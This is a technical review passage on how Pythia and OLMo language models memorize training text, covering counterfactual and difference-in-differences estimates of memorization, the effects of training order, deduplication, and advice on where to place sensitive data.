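A model can sometimes continue a passage correctly before training on it, because the wording is predictable or because a copy appeared earlier in the data. To measure the effect of training on the passage, researchers therefore have to estimate how well the model would have predicted it without that training. They can do this for Pythia because the order of its training data is public. These estimates show that training on a passage improves the model's predictions of it for a while, but usually by far too little for the model to reproduce it word for word.

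### Extraction before exposure

In Leybzon and Kervadec's OLMo study, half of the sequences that the finished model could reproduce first became extractable within the first 6 percent of training. If these sequences were spread evenly over the run, the model had trained on the sampled copies of only 6 percent of them by then, so at least 44 percent of all the sequences must have become extractable before the model reached the sampled copy. That percentage would be smaller if the memorized sequences came mostly from the start of the run. Biderman's group found no such concentration in Pythia, where memorized sequences are spread through the training order roughly as they would be by chance.

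With Pythia, a researcher can check each case by running the extractability test at the last checkpoint before exposure. If the model already passes there, the exposure cannot be the reason. The reason is harder to find, because a search of the earlier batches may turn up an exact copy but can easily miss a near-copy with a different name or date.

In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) found that near-copies matter a great deal. They trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They then prompted each model with the first 25 tokens of every training document and noted every case in which it reproduced the next 25. They deleted these 50-token sequences wherever they occurred in the data and trained new models from scratch on the rest. The new models could still reproduce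 up to 40 percent of the deleted sequences.

Liu's team searched the original data for text resembling a few of these surviving sequences and found near-copies of each. They also tried a much stricter filter that deleted any stretch of text sharing five consecutive tokens with a listed sequence. About 1 percent of the sequences survived, mostly simple patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated the experiment in *Train Once, Answer All* while retraining the newer OLMo-2-1B. Their model completed 74.4 percent of the test sequences word for word without having trained on an exact copy of any of them.

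The deleted copies do not necessarily account for all of the other 60 percent in Liu's experiment. Liu's team selected sequences that the first model could reproduce, and some of these were probably borderline, so a second model trained on the full data would have missed some of them too. Retraining on the unchanged data with a different random seed would show how many.

### Memorization as a causal effect

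Lesci and colleagues define memorization as the difference between how well a model predicts a sequence after training on it and how well the same model would have predicted it otherwise. They call this counterfactual memorization. For a sequence $x$ with its exposure at step $g$, measured at checkpoint $c$, it is

$$\tau_{x,c} = Y_c(x;g) - Y_c(x;\infty)$$

$Y$ is any performance measure for which higher is better. Lesci et al. mainly use the log-likelihood of the whole sequence. The symbol $\infty$ stands for a run in which the model never trains on $x$. The first term can be measured from the checkpoint, but the second has to be estimated because it describes a run that never took place.

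Extractability fits this definition if $Y$ is 1 for a sequence that passes the test and 0 for one that fails. Counting every pass as memorization assumes that the second term is zero, meaning the model would have failed the test without seeing the sequence in training. Lesci and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for long and complex strings but not for short or simple ones. The retraining experiments suggest that the assumption is often wrong for 50-token sequences too.

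One way to estimate the second term is to train many models, some with the sequence and some without. This gives an estimate for each sequence, but it takes a lot of compute and measures the average effect over training runs rather than the effect on one particular model. Influence functions instead approximate how the weights would change if the sequence were missing. They assume that training has converged and that the loss is bowl-shaped. Neither assumption holds for a language model, and a checkpoint from the middle of training has by definition not converged.

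Lesci's group instead borrowed a method from economics called difference-in-differences. Economists use it, for example, to study a new law by comparing the change in a region that adopted it with the change in a region that did not. The method works on groups, so the target becomes the average effect on all sequences with the same exposure step:

$$\tau_{g,c} = \mathbb{E}\left[\tau_{x,c} \mid g\right]$$

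$\mathbb{E}$ is an average, and $\mid g$ restricts it to the sequences that the model trained on at step $g$.

### Deriving the estimator

Comparing the group with held-out text, which the model never trains on, gives the estimate $\bar{Y}_c(g) - \bar{Y}_c(\infty)$, where $\bar{Y}_c(g)$ and $\bar{Y}_c(\infty)$ are the average performance on the group and on the held-out text at checkpoint $c$. This works if both sets are random samples from the same source. But EleutherAI removed near-duplicates from the training data and not from the held-out set, so one set may be easier to predict for reasons unrelated to exposure.

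Difference-in-differences allows for this by starting from the last checkpoint before exposure, written $g-1$. Without exposure, the group's performance at checkpoint $c$ would equal its performance at $g-1$ plus whatever it gained in between:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y_c(x;\infty)\mid g] = \mathbb{E}[Y_{g-1}(x;\infty)\mid g] + \mathbb{E}[Y_c(x;\infty) - Y_{g-1}(x;\infty)\mid g]$$

This is true by arithmetic, but both terms on the right still refer to a run without the exposure. Two assumptions let us replace them with measured values.

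No anticipation means that training on a sequence has no effect before it happens. At checkpoint $g-1$ the model has not yet trained on the group, so its performance is the same whether or not it later does. The measured average $\bar{Y}_{g-1}(g)$ can therefore replace the first term.

Parallel trends means that, without exposure, the group would have improved by the same amount as the held-out text, so the measured change $\bar{Y}_c(\infty) - \bar{Y}_{g-1}(\infty)$ can replace the second term. The model's general progress must raise both averages equally, but one set can be easier to predict than the other.

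Subtracting this estimate from the group's measured performance gives

$$\hat{\tau}_{g,c} = \left[\bar{Y}_c(g) - \bar{Y}_{g-1}(g)\right] - \left[\bar{Y}_c(\infty) - \bar{Y}_{g-1}(\infty)\right]$$

The four loss values in the following example are invented.

| Average loss per token (invented) | Last checkpoint before exposure | First checkpoint after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences trained on in between | 3.10 | 2.85 | −0.25 |
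| Held-out sequences | 3.20 | 3.05 | −0.15 |

The loss on the trained sequences fell by 0.25, but the loss on text that the model never trained on fell by 0.15 over the same steps. General learning accounts for that much, and exposure for the remaining 0.10. Comparing only the two later values would give 0.20, twice the right answer, because the trained sequences were already easier by 0.10 before the model reached them. (Lower loss is better, so in terms of log-likelihood the effect is positive. Over the 2,048 predictions in a sequence it adds up to about 205.)

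The method also has less random error than the simple comparison. Sequences differ widely in difficulty, but a hard sequence is hard at both checkpoints, so its difficulty mostly cancels out. If performance at the two checkpoints has a correlation of $\rho$, and all the averages vary equally, the method's variance is $2(1-\rho)$ times that of the simple comparison, or one fifth of it when $\rho = 0.9$.

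### Where duplicates could break the assumptions

The no-anticipation assumption certainly holds for a sequence that occurs once, since later batches cannot affect earlier weights. But if a copy of the sequence appeared 10,000 steps earlier, the checkpoint before the second occurrence already contains some of what the model learned from that copy, so the estimator measures only what the second occurrence added. That is a sensible quantity to measure, but it is smaller than the total effect of having the text in the data.

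Later copies of a training sequence violate parallel trends. Each one lowers the loss on the sequence again, and the estimator counts the improvement as a lasting effect of the original exposure. Copies of held-out passages in the training data lower the held-out loss further, so the estimator subtracts too much and underestimates the effect. When both sets have equally many copies, the errors tend to cancel.

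Lesci's group limited these problems by using the deduplicated models and only their first pass through the data. They also confirmed with Pythia's developers that the Pile's held-out set had not been used in training. But deduplication only removes documents above a similarity threshold, and a model can learn a text from heavily altered copies. Liu and colleagues showed this by fine-tuning models on versions of a text that each had about half their tokens replaced at random. Even their smallest model, with half a billion parameters, could then complete the original word for word.

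The parallel trends assumption can also fail without duplicates. If one group happened to contain more program code than the held-out set while the model was improving quickly at code, the estimated effect of exposure would wrongly include the group's extra progress. EleutherAI shuffled the documents, so such imbalances should come only from chance and average out over many groups.

### The experiment on Pythia

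Pythia's later checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so Lesci et al. treated all the batches between two neighbouring checkpoints as a single exposure. They drew 10 batches at random from each of these groups, and 10 sequences from each batch, which gave 14,300 sequences for the whole run. The main analysis uses the 9,500 from the first 95 groups. They also added 2,000 held-out sequences. They report results for the 70M, 160M, 410M, 1.4B, 6.9B and 12B models.

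The estimates for each model form a grid, called its memorization profile, with one row per exposure group and one column per checkpoint. The small profile below is an invented example. Each value is the reduction in loss due to exposure, and a dot marks an estimate that cannot be distinguished from zero.

| Exposure group | Step 20,000 | Step 50,000 | Step 80,000 | Step 95,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
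| Up to step 20,000 | 0.10 | 0.02 | · | · |
| Up to step 50,000 | not yet seen | 0.07 | 0.03 | · |
| Up to step 80,000 | not yet seen | not yet seen | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The diagonal, from 0.10 to 0.05, shows the immediate effect, measured at the first checkpoint after exposure. The cells to its right in each row show how much of the effect persists as training continues. The last column shows what remains at the end, which Lesci's group call residual memorization. The cells before exposure should be zero, because the model has not yet been trained on the text.

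A dot means that the effect is too small to detect with 100 sequences, so the model may not have forgotten everything. A full profile has 4,560 cells on or after the diagonal. If each had a 5 percent chance of a false positive, more than 200 would look significant even if the model had memorized nothing. Lesci's group therefore used confidence intervals that hold for all the cells jointly.

Their main findings were:

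- The immediate effect is stronger early in training than late. It follows the learning rate.
- The effect lasts longer in larger models. In the 70M model they detected no effect beyond the first checkpoint after exposure. In the others the average effect shrinks at first and then levels off about 25,000 steps after exposure.
- At step 95,000, many groups show no detectable effect. The groups that the model trained on last show the most.
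- Profiles of different sizes resemble each other. The 410M model's profile is a good guide to the 12B model's, while those of the 70M and 160M models are less so.

Lesci and colleagues suggest that the learning rate explains why groups seen early in training have a strong immediate effect but a weak residual one. At a high rate, each update moves the weights far towards predicting its own batch, but later updates are also large and overwrite much of that change. At a low rate, the model learns less from each batch and also forgets less.

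But the residual effect would be larger for recent groups even if the learning rate never changed. If the effect takes 25,000 steps to level off, it is still shrinking at step 95,000 for every group seen after step 70,000. A fairer test would compare groups at the same delay, such as the step 20,000 group at step 35,000 and the step 80,000 group at step 95,000. The levelling-off is also hard to interpret, because the average at each delay covers different groups. In the main analysis, only groups seen by step 15,000 can be measured 80,000 steps later.

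The learning rate also complicates the comparison between sizes, because Pythia's larger models used lower rates. If lower rates reduce overwriting, they could explain some of the persistence attributed to size. The stronger immediate effect in larger models is harder to explain this way, because a lower rate should weaken that effect.

### Detecting what a checkpoint has just trained on

A year earlier, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, had used almost the same calculation for a different purpose. They wanted an auditor to be able to check whether a developer had really trained a model on the data it declared. Their memorization measure for a sequence $d$ and a checkpoint $W$ is the average held-out loss minus the loss on the sequence:

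$$M(d,W) = \bar{L}_{\text{held-out}}(W) - L(d,W)$$

Choi's group also looks at how much $M$ rises from one checkpoint to the next. In the invented example, $M$ rises by 0.10, from 0.10 ($3.20-3.10$) to 0.20 ($3.05-2.85$). This increase is the difference-in-differences estimate of the immediate effect, although the group does not present it as a causal estimate.

They divided the training data into segments between neighbouring checkpoints and tested deduplicated Pythia models at 70M, 410M and 1B, using up to 10 percent of the sequences in each segment. On average, $M$ was highest at the checkpoint immediately after the segment and then declined gradually. They found the same pattern in a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model they trained themselves. The pattern disappeared when they matched that model's checkpoints with a random data order instead of the real one, so it depends on what the model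 had just trained on.

In Pythia-70M, the effect of having just seen a sequence was visible near the middle of training but weak by the end. Over the last 18 checkpoints, the model's improvements on sequences it had just trained on largely overlapped with its improvements on held-out text. In Pythia-1B, the effect was clearer and still visible at the last few checkpoints. By then the deduplicated models were well into their second pass through the data, so the effect does not require text that is new to the model. Sampling 0.1 percent of the sequences, or about 1,000 per segment, was enough to see the effect in the larger models.

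An average effect can come from a small improvement on nearly every sequence or a large one on a few. Choi's group provide evidence on this with their test for skipped data. They set a threshold at the 10th percentile of improvement on held-out sequences, then measure what share of the supposedly trained sequences fall below it. If the developer skipped the whole segment, about a tenth should. Dividing the observed share by the held-out share of one tenth gives a rough upper limit on the fraction of the segment that the developer skipped.

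For Pythia-1B with checkpoints 5,000 steps apart, this ratio was about 0.05 when the model had trained on everything, meaning that only about one trained sequence in 200 improved as little as the bottom tenth of the held-out ones. Exposure therefore had some effect on most sequences. The test did not work well on Pythia-70M, where the improvements on trained and held-out sequences are harder to separate.

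Later work found a similar rise and decline in other models. Bordt and Pawelczyk report that the likelihood of a batch jumps as soon as OLMo-2-1B has trained on it, then loses a significant part of that gain. *LLM360* (2023), which introduced the Amber model, used the memorization score instead of loss, so its results concern generated text. Amber's checkpoints scored much higher on the data they had seen most recently than on earlier data. For each portion of the data, the score dipped a little with further training and then rose again. General learning may explain the later rise, since a better model will guess more tokens of any text. A comparison with held-out text would show how much of the rise is due to general learning.

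These studies can measure the effect of seeing a sequence only at the point in training when the model saw it. Eichin and colleagues avoid this limit by simulating an update at each Pythia checkpoint. They insert their chosen sequences into a batch from the end of the training data and calculate how an update on that batch would affect those sequences. They can therefore examine the same sequence at any stage of training, but the simulated update is approximate. Pythia's optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes, keeps two running averages of past gradients, which EleutherAI did not publish. Eichin and colleagues left one out and estimated the other from separate training data.

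### From lower loss to verbatim reproduction

Exposure can lower loss measurably without making any sequence extractable. In the invented example, the sequences would have had a loss of 2.95 without exposure, and exposure lowered it to 2.85. This raises the typical probability of the true token from about 0.052 to 0.058. At most positions where the true token is that improbable, another token will still rank first, so the sequence will fail the extraction test.

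The same small gain can make a sequence extractable when the model already predicts every token correctly except one, where the true token narrowly trails another. In that case, seeing the sequence made it extractable, but most of the model's ability to continue the passage came from the rest of its training.

A negligible average effect also doesn't rule out verbatim memorization of individual sequences. Suppose exposure reduces the loss on one sequence in a group of 100 from 2.95 to 0.05 and does nothing for the rest. The model has almost certainly memorized that sequence, but the group's average loss falls by only 0.029. Biderman and colleagues found that Pythia-12B could reproduce the tested opening of 1.62 percent of sequences, which is one or two in each of Lesci's groups. A group with no detectable residual effect could easily include that many memorized sequences.

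Loss and extractability can move in opposite directions. *Studying Memorization Dynamics in Large Language Models Across Pre-Training* reports that models made by averaging the weights of several others seemed to overfit less, judged by loss, but more of their training text could often be extracted than from any of the original models. In the same experiments, data from the final phase of training was significantly more extractable than earlier data, so recent exposure can affect verbatim reproduction as well as loss. But recency does not fully explain memorization. In *For Better or for Worse, Transformers Seek Patterns for Memorization*, Panwar, Weiss and colleagues (2025) followed models through repeated passes over their data and concluded that pattern recognition appears to drive what they memorize.

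Researchers could measure the effect of exposure on extractability because Lesci's estimator works with any measure of performance. They would run the 32-token test on each sequence at the last checkpoint before exposure and the first one after it, calculate the change in the share of sequences that pass, and subtract the same change for held-out text. Sequences that switch between passing and failing would mostly cancel out, since about as many start passing as stop. The main obstacle is sample size. If 1.6 percent of sequences pass without exposure and exposure adds 0.2 percentage points, a simple comparison of two groups needs roughly 60,000 sequences in each to detect the difference reliably. Testing the same sequences twice would reduce that number, but 100 per group would still be far too few.

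## Whether a sequence's place in the training order matters

A Pythia model trains on some passages in its first few steps and on others just before it finishes. If the late passages were more likely to be memorized, a developer could protect sensitive text by moving it earlier in the training order. Pythia's developers tested this in 2023 and found that a passage's position made little difference to whether the finished model could reproduce it. Later studies found an effect of position, but several measured something else, and in Pythia the effect on any single passage is tiny.

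### Counting memorized sequences by position

In the Pythia paper, Biderman and colleagues expected the models to memorize text seen late in training more than text seen early. Several of them thought of a transformer, the type of network Pythia uses, as adding new information to its internal representations and then reworking the whole. The model would have had less time to integrate the text it saw last, so it would be more likely to retain that text word for word.

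To check this, they ran the 32-token test on the start of every training sequence, using the finished standard and deduplicated 12B models. They then divided the data, in training order, into slices of 512 sequences and counted the extractable sequences in each.

If position makes no difference, the counts should vary from slice to slice only by chance. Statisticians describe this situation with a Poisson process, a model of events that occur independently of each other at a constant average rate, such as calls arriving at a switchboard. The probability of finding exactly $k$ events in a slice is

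$$P(k) = \frac{\lambda^k e^{-\lambda}}{k!}$$

where $\lambda$ is the average number per slice. The 12B model can reproduce 1.62 percent of the openings, so a slice of 512 contains about 8.3 on average. According to the formula, about 14 percent of slices should contain exactly 8, about one in 4,000 should contain none, and about one in 2,500 should contain 20 or more. If the memorized sequences were bunched towards the end, late slices would have high counts and early slices low ones, and both extremes would be more common than this.

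Biderman's group used a quantile-quantile plot to compare the real counts with the best-fitting Poisson distribution. The plot pairs the slices' counts, sorted from lowest to highest, with sorted counts drawn from that distribution. If the two distributions match, the points form a straight diagonal line. The fit was extremely good for both 12B models, and other slice sizes gave similar results. The group concluded that training order has little impact on memorization, and that developers can't protect a passage from being memorized by placing it at the beginning or end of training.

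### What the plot could miss

Sorting the slices by count throws away their order, which is the very thing in question. A gradual trend over training can appear in the plot only indirectly, as extra spread in the counts. Suppose the rate of extractable sequences rose steadily from 10 percent below average at the start to 10 percent above it at the end. The variance of the counts would be

$$\lambda + \frac{(0.2\lambda)^2}{12} \approx 8.3 + 0.23$$

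which is less than 3 percent higher than with no trend at all. Nobody would see that in a plot. But the second half of the data would contain about 119,000 more memorized sequences than the first, out of 2.4 million, and chance alone would produce a difference of only about 1,500. The plot does rule out a strong trend. If the rate had tripled over the run, the standard deviation of the counts would be about 30 percent larger, and the points would visibly leave the diagonal.

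Comparing the two halves directly would be a much more sensitive test. It would not require running a model, because the group published a list of the extractable sequences and their positions.

Repetition also hides any effect of position. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, by Jing Huang, Diyi Yang and Christopher Potts, examined a sample of 5,000 sequences and found that 94 percent of those the 6.9B model had memorized occur at least once in every 5 million training examples, or at least 29 times over the whole run. If the model could recite such a passage only because it had seen the last copy recently, the earlier copies would still pass the test because they have the same wording. Each copy that opens a sequence would add to the count for its own slice of the data, so the counts would be even across slices although recency explained all the memorization. An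 effect of position can show up only in passages with very few copies, which are a small part of the memorized total.

### Position in the data and time of first success

The Poisson test examines where the finished model's memorized sequences lie in the training data. Leybzon and Kervadec instead followed a set of sequences through successive checkpoints to see when the model could first reproduce them. They present their results as contradicting the Pythia paper, which they summarize as showing that memorization is about equally likely at each step of training.

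The Pythia paper states that roughly the same number of memorized sequences can be found between each pair of checkpoints. These are sequences that the model trained on between the two checkpoints and could reproduce at the end of training. The paper does not report when the model became able to reproduce them.

Both results can be true of one model. For example, a model might memorize 1,000 sequences spread evenly through the data, ten in each percent of the run. If half of them are licence notices and similar boilerplate, the model can complete those after 6 percent of training because it has already seen many copies. The number of extractable sequences then rises steeply at the start, as Leybzon and Kervadec found, while the number of memorized sequences at each position in the training order stays flat, as Biderman's group found.

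Leybzon and Kervadec did not have OLMo's data order, so they could not have used their OLMo sample to test whether position matters. Their Pythia sample was better suited, because they drew equal numbers of sequences from 100 segments of the training data. Counting the extractable sequences in each segment, with about 50 per segment, would have repeated the Poisson test on a small scale.

### Traces of the training order

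A palimpsest is a parchment whose older text still shows through newer writing. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025), by Rohith Kuditipudi, Jing Huang and colleagues at Stanford, describes language models' memorization as palimpsestic. This means that every training example influences the final model, but later examples weaken the effect of earlier ones. A model should therefore assign slightly higher probabilities to text it trained on later.

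They test this on a random sample of $n$ training sequences. For each sequence $x_i$, they compute the probability $\mu(x_i)$ that the model gives it and divide by the probability $\mu_0(x_i)$ from a reference model that did not train on the data in the same order. The reference model allows for the fact that some texts are easier to predict than others. They then calculate

$$\phi = \rho\left(\left\{\log \frac{\mu(x_i)}{\mu_0(x_i)}\right\}_{i=1}^{n},\ \{t_i\}_{i=1}^{n}\right)$$

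where $t_i$ is the sequence's place in the training order and $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation. This correlation compares two rankings and runs from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical). A standard Pythia model makes a good reference for a deduplicated one, since it trained on nearly the same text in a different order.

EleutherAI shuffled the data before training, so each sequence's position is random and unrelated to its text. If a model's probabilities for the sequences correlate with their positions too strongly for chance, the training order must be the cause. As a check, Kuditipudi's group compared the finished standard and deduplicated 6.9B models against the deduplicated model's training order. Only the deduplicated model's probabilities were clearly correlated with that order.

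The tests covered five sets of models, two from Pythia and three from OLMo, on up to a million sequences of 64 tokens each. The correlations were mostly between 0.001 and 0.1. With a correlation of 0.1, the model would favor the later of two randomly chosen sequences about 53 percent of the time. With 0.01, the figure would be about 50.3 percent. These effects are tiny, but they can be detected in a large sample. For large $n$, the correlation divided by its standard error is about $\rho\sqrt{n}$, so a correlation of 0.01 in a million sequences is 10 standard errors from zero. The probability of getting a correlation that large by chance is about $10^{-23}$.

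The trace also survives fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular purpose. Kuditipudi's group tested 29 models that other developers had fine-tuned from Pythia and found a p-value of $10^{-8}$ or lower for all but four. Three of those four had become much worse at predicting the original training data, with a loss of 4.5 to 5.6, compared with about 3 for their base models.

They also found that the probabilities from the 2.8B deduplicated model correlated with the data order of the standard Pile ($p \approx 10^{-60}$), which strongly suggests that EleutherAI trained this model on the wrong version of the data. Lesci and colleagues had excluded the 2.8B model because of a similar suspicion.

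These tests measure probabilities, but Kuditipudi's group also looked for the training order in generated text. They had checkpoints of the deduplicated 6.9B model continue short prompts from the Pile and counted how many eight-token runs in the output appear in each of the first 100,000 training batches. If the model copies more from recent batches, the number of matches should rise with the batch number. The table gives the median p-value over ten trials, by checkpoint and amount of text.

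| Checkpoint | 1.28 million tokens | 6.4 million tokens | 19.2 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 100,000 | 0.025 | 0.0020 | 0.00026 |
| Step 110,000 | 0.26 | 0.093 | 0.044 |
| Step 120,000 | 0.30 | 0.084 | 0.087 |
| Step 130,000 | 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.044 |
| Step 143,000 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.29 |

Even at step 100,000, right after the last of these batches, it took millions of generated tokens to detect the training order with confidence. In text from the finished model, the test did not detect it at all. This is close to what the Poisson test suggests. Position affects the model's probabilities but rarely determines whether it reproduces a passage.

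Biderman has since changed her view. In *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) describe the Poisson test as an initial null result and write that later work with better methods confirmed the original hypothesis, citing Lesci's memorization profiles and the Kuditipudi paper. Both studies support the hypothesis for predictions, but the hypothesis was about verbatim memorization, and neither study measured how a sequence's position in the training order affects 32-token extractability. The 2023 finding is therefore less thoroughly overturned than the 2026 paper suggests.

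### Late data in OLMo-2

*Studying Memorization Dynamics in Large Language Models Across Pre-Training*, a short paper from 2026, provides better evidence about verbatim reproduction, using a newer model, OLMo-2 13B. The model reproduced data from its cooldown, a final phase in which the learning rate falls towards zero, more readily than earlier data, even though it had seen the cooldown data fewer times in total. The researchers attribute this to forgetting, since the model trains on much other text after the early data.

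Cooldown text differs from earlier text in more than recency. Developers usually switch to a smaller, more carefully selected set of texts for the cooldown, with more reference works, mathematics and question-and-answer material. Some of this text may be easier to reproduce. The learning rate is also lower, so later updates overwrite less. Because these changes happen together, the comparison can't separate the effect of position from the effects of content and learning rate. Pythia has no separate cooldown, so passages late in its training don't belong to a distinct phase.

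OLMo-2 allows a cleaner test. Its developers ran the cooldown of the 1B and 7B models three times each, on the same 50 billion tokens in different random orders, so a passage's position varies between runs. Kuditipudi's group used these checkpoints to identify which one had produced a given text, but the same checkpoints could also be used to test whether a passage is easier to extract when it appears later in training.

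### Injecting new text at chosen checkpoints

Late in an ordinary training run, the model is better than it was early on, the learning rate is lower, and less training remains. A correlation between a passage's position and its memorization therefore combines the effects of all three. Huang, Yang and Potts separated these effects by inserting new text into Pythia's training.

They start from a saved checkpoint and train two copies of it. The control copy continues on the original data, while the treatment copy trains on the same data with chosen sequences replacing some of the original ones at regular intervals. The copies are otherwise alike, so the control shows what the model would have done without the new text. Lesci's group had to estimate that baseline from held-out text.

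The optimizer's running averages of past gradients are unpublished, which is a problem here too, because starting with empty averages would give the first few batches too much influence. In most of their experiments, Huang's team therefore trained on a million examples to build up realistic averages before injecting anything.

The injected text consists of 100 passages of 256 tokens each, taken from web pages published after the Pile was collected. The team checked that each passage shares fewer than 50 consecutive characters with the Pile. They also made a scrambled version of each passage by shuffling its tokens, which keeps the vocabulary but removes nearly all structure.

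Memorization was measured by the longest stretch of a passage that the model could reproduce. The model was prompted with every run of 8, 16, 32 or 64 tokens in the passage, and the score was the largest number of continuation tokens it matched from any one prompt. A 256-token passage gives up to about 900 prompts, so this test is much more generous than trying one 32-token prompt.

#### One exposure

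The first experiment tested whether a model can memorize a passage after seeing it once. The team resumed training from the step 80,000 checkpoints of the 2.8B and 6.9B models, injected a passage into a single batch, and checked the models every 10 steps for 200 steps. The matches between the models' output and the passage were longest 25 to 100 steps after the exposure, probably because the optimizer's running averages carry part of each gradient into later updates.

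Even at this peak, with batches of 128 sequences, the 6.9B model reproduced only about 12 tokens of an ordinary passage and about 5 of a scrambled one. Larger batches made the matches shorter, as expected, since each sequence then contributes a smaller share of the update. Pythia's real training used batches eight times as large. Huang's team concludes that a model smaller than 6.9B is extremely unlikely to memorize an arbitrary passage from one exposure in real training.

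In the 6.9B model, 6 percent of the memorized sequences fell below the team's frequency threshold, so they seemed to occur only rarely in the data. The team read through them and found that all were templates, slight variants of common texts, regular patterns such as number sequences, or combinations of frequent phrases. In some cases, a checkpoint saved before the sequence appeared in training could already reproduce it.

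If a passage must be seen many times to be memorized, it has no single place in the training order. The even spread found by the Poisson test would then be unsurprising, and data order would matter mainly because it determines when the last copy appears.

#### The same text at different stages

To test timing, the team injected the same kind of text at training steps 1,000, 10,000 and 80,000 of the 160M and 2.8B models. A passage appeared once in every 50,000 examples in one set of runs and once in every 10,000 in another. They tested the 160M model after 40 appearances and the 2.8B model after 20.

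Later checkpoints memorized longer stretches, and so did the larger model, although it had seen the text half as often. The scrambled passages were harder to memorize than the originals, except at step 10,000 of the 2.8B model. They also became easier to memorize later in training, so the improvement can't come only from the model getting better at predicting normal English. Huang, Yang and Potts suggest that the model may also learn a more general way of storing text, perhaps from training on web addresses and other near-random strings.

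This comparison across runs is better evidence about cause than any comparison within one run, because the model's state when it receives the text varies while the number of exposures and the interval before the test stay the same at every checkpoint. If the constant learning rate of 0.0001 described in the paper applies to all these runs, it can't explain the difference either.

The frequencies are high, though. A sequence that appears once in every 50,000 examples would appear about 2,900 times over a full Pythia run, and one that appears once in every 10,000 would appear about 14,600 times. The finding applies most directly to boilerplate, and much less to a private letter that appears once or twice. The earliest checkpoint also changes a lot during the experiment. At step 1,000 the model has trained on about a million sequences, and 40 appearances at one in 50,000 take another two million,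 so by the time of the test it has had three times as much training as it had at step 1,000.

### Learning a passage and keeping it

Huang's team tested the models while the injections were still recent, so the experiment measures how readily a model memorizes a passage. The finished model's ability to reproduce the passage also depends on how much of it the model retains through later training. Studies that measure only memorization or only retention can seem to disagree.

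Lesci and colleagues found that exposure to a sequence has a stronger immediate effect early in Pythia's training, whereas Huang's team found that later checkpoints memorize more. The learning rate probably explains the difference. In Pythia's actual training run, the 160M model's learning rate peaked at 0.0006 and then fell, so early updates were large enough to make up for the model being less capable at that stage. When the learning rate is the same, the more capable later checkpoints memorize more.

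Models may learn facts differently from how they memorize exact wording. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) found that training on more data did not significantly improve a model's ability to acquire and keep facts. This doesn't contradict Huang's result, because a model can learn a fact without being able to repeat the sentence that stated it. But it is a reason not to extend Huang's result beyond verbatim text.

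Chang and colleagues also found that forgetting follows a power law in the number of training steps, so most of it happens soon after exposure. Suppose the share a model retains after $d$ further steps is proportional to $d^{-0.2}$ (an invented exponent). Moving a passage from 1,000 steps before the end of a Pythia run to the middle would reduce what the finished model retains by 57 percent. Moving it from the middle to the very start would reduce the remainder by only 13 percent. Lesci's estimates, which level off about 25,000 steps after exposure, also suggest that the greatest difference is between the last part of training and everything before it.

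In their 2026 paper, Biderman and colleagues report that models seem to be most "absorbent" between 10 and 20 percent of the way through training. They suggest that the timing depends on how much spare capacity a model has, how well it knows the language, and what else it is learning at that stage. In Pythia, the learning rate is still above 90 percent of its peak at that point, which alone might explain why the model would be most absorbent then. Biderman and colleagues consider it an open question when to introduce sensitive data.

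### Where to put sensitive text

Researchers have given conflicting advice on where to place sensitive sequences in the training order. The Pythia paper found that position had no effect on memorization, but it still recommends placing these sequences at the beginning so that developers can test an early checkpoint and stop the run if the model has memorized something it shouldn't have.

Checking an early checkpoint for memorization is useful only if the results reliably predict what the finished model will memorize. Biderman and colleagues tested this in their companion paper on memorization and found that early checkpoints were largely unreliable predictors. After about 16 percent of training, the 12B model could reproduce only half of the early sequences that it could reproduce at the end. A developer who found no memorized sequences at that point could not safely conclude that the finished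 model would have none.

Leybzon and Kervadec tentatively recommend placing sensitive passages in the middle of training. In their OLMo curves, the number of extractable sequences grows fastest at the beginning and jumps at the end, and they treat this growth as the rate at which the model memorizes the data it is currently training on. But the jump at the end comes from how they selected the sequences, and at the beginning the model could probably complete many sequences it had not yet trained on. The curves therefore provide little evidence about where a sensitive passage should go.

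*Hubble* tests placement most directly. The researchers trained six one-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each and inserted the same kinds of test passages during only one part of training. Two models received them in the first or second half, and four in one of the four quarters. The models memorized the passages less when they appeared only early in training, and the researchers recommend putting sensitive data early in training.

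So Hubble and the Pythia team both recommend early placement, but their reasons are in tension. Hubble recommends it because the model will forget the text, and the Pythia team because an early test will show what the finished model has memorized. The more the model forgets, the more often an early test will flag text that the finished model hasn't memorized, and the developer might throw away a usable model. A developer who relies on forgetting should test again at the end of training.

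Early placement still seems the best of these options for text that appears only a few times. It does little for text with many copies unless the developer also finds and moves the near-copies. A developer who can identify a sensitive passage well enough to move it could usually delete it instead. Reordering is therefore most useful for whole collections, such as court records or email archives, that a developer considers risky but still wants to train on.

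### Retrained models with other data orders

The extra Pythia runs use other random seeds, so a passage that comes at the start of one run may come near the end of another. *PolyPythias* (2025) describes 45 of these runs, which bring the total to ten seeds at each of five smaller model sizes.

This would let researchers study position without comparing different texts. They could take passages that only some of the ten models can reproduce and check whether each passage tends to come later in the runs that memorized it. The passage's difficulty and number of copies would be the same in every run, although researchers would still need to record where the other copies fall. The cuts between sequences may also differ between seeds, in which case researchers would have to follow the passage itself and use the same prompt in every run.

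*PolyPythias* does not include such a test. It examines how stable the models' benchmark performance, internal representations and parameters are across seeds, and mentions memorization as a subject for further study. The 2026 paper by Biderman and colleagues reviews research on memorization and cites no study that uses the new runs this way. Kuditipudi's and Huang's groups both used the original Pythia runs. A test on the new runs would also leave out models with more than 410 million parameters, and larger models retain what they learn for longer.

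## Repeated text, deduplicated training and kinds of memorized sequence

Most of what Pythia models memorize occurs many times in the training data, and the models trained on deduplicated data memorize about a fifth less than the standard ones. Most of what they still memorize has more than five exact copies, because deduplication removes whole duplicate documents but leaves passages that different documents share. To understand what remains, researchers have sorted the memorized sequences into three kinds and counted each kind at several checkpoints.

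### Memorization in the standard and deduplicated models

Biderman and colleagues ran the 32-token test on both versions of each model. They plot the rates but don't print most of them.

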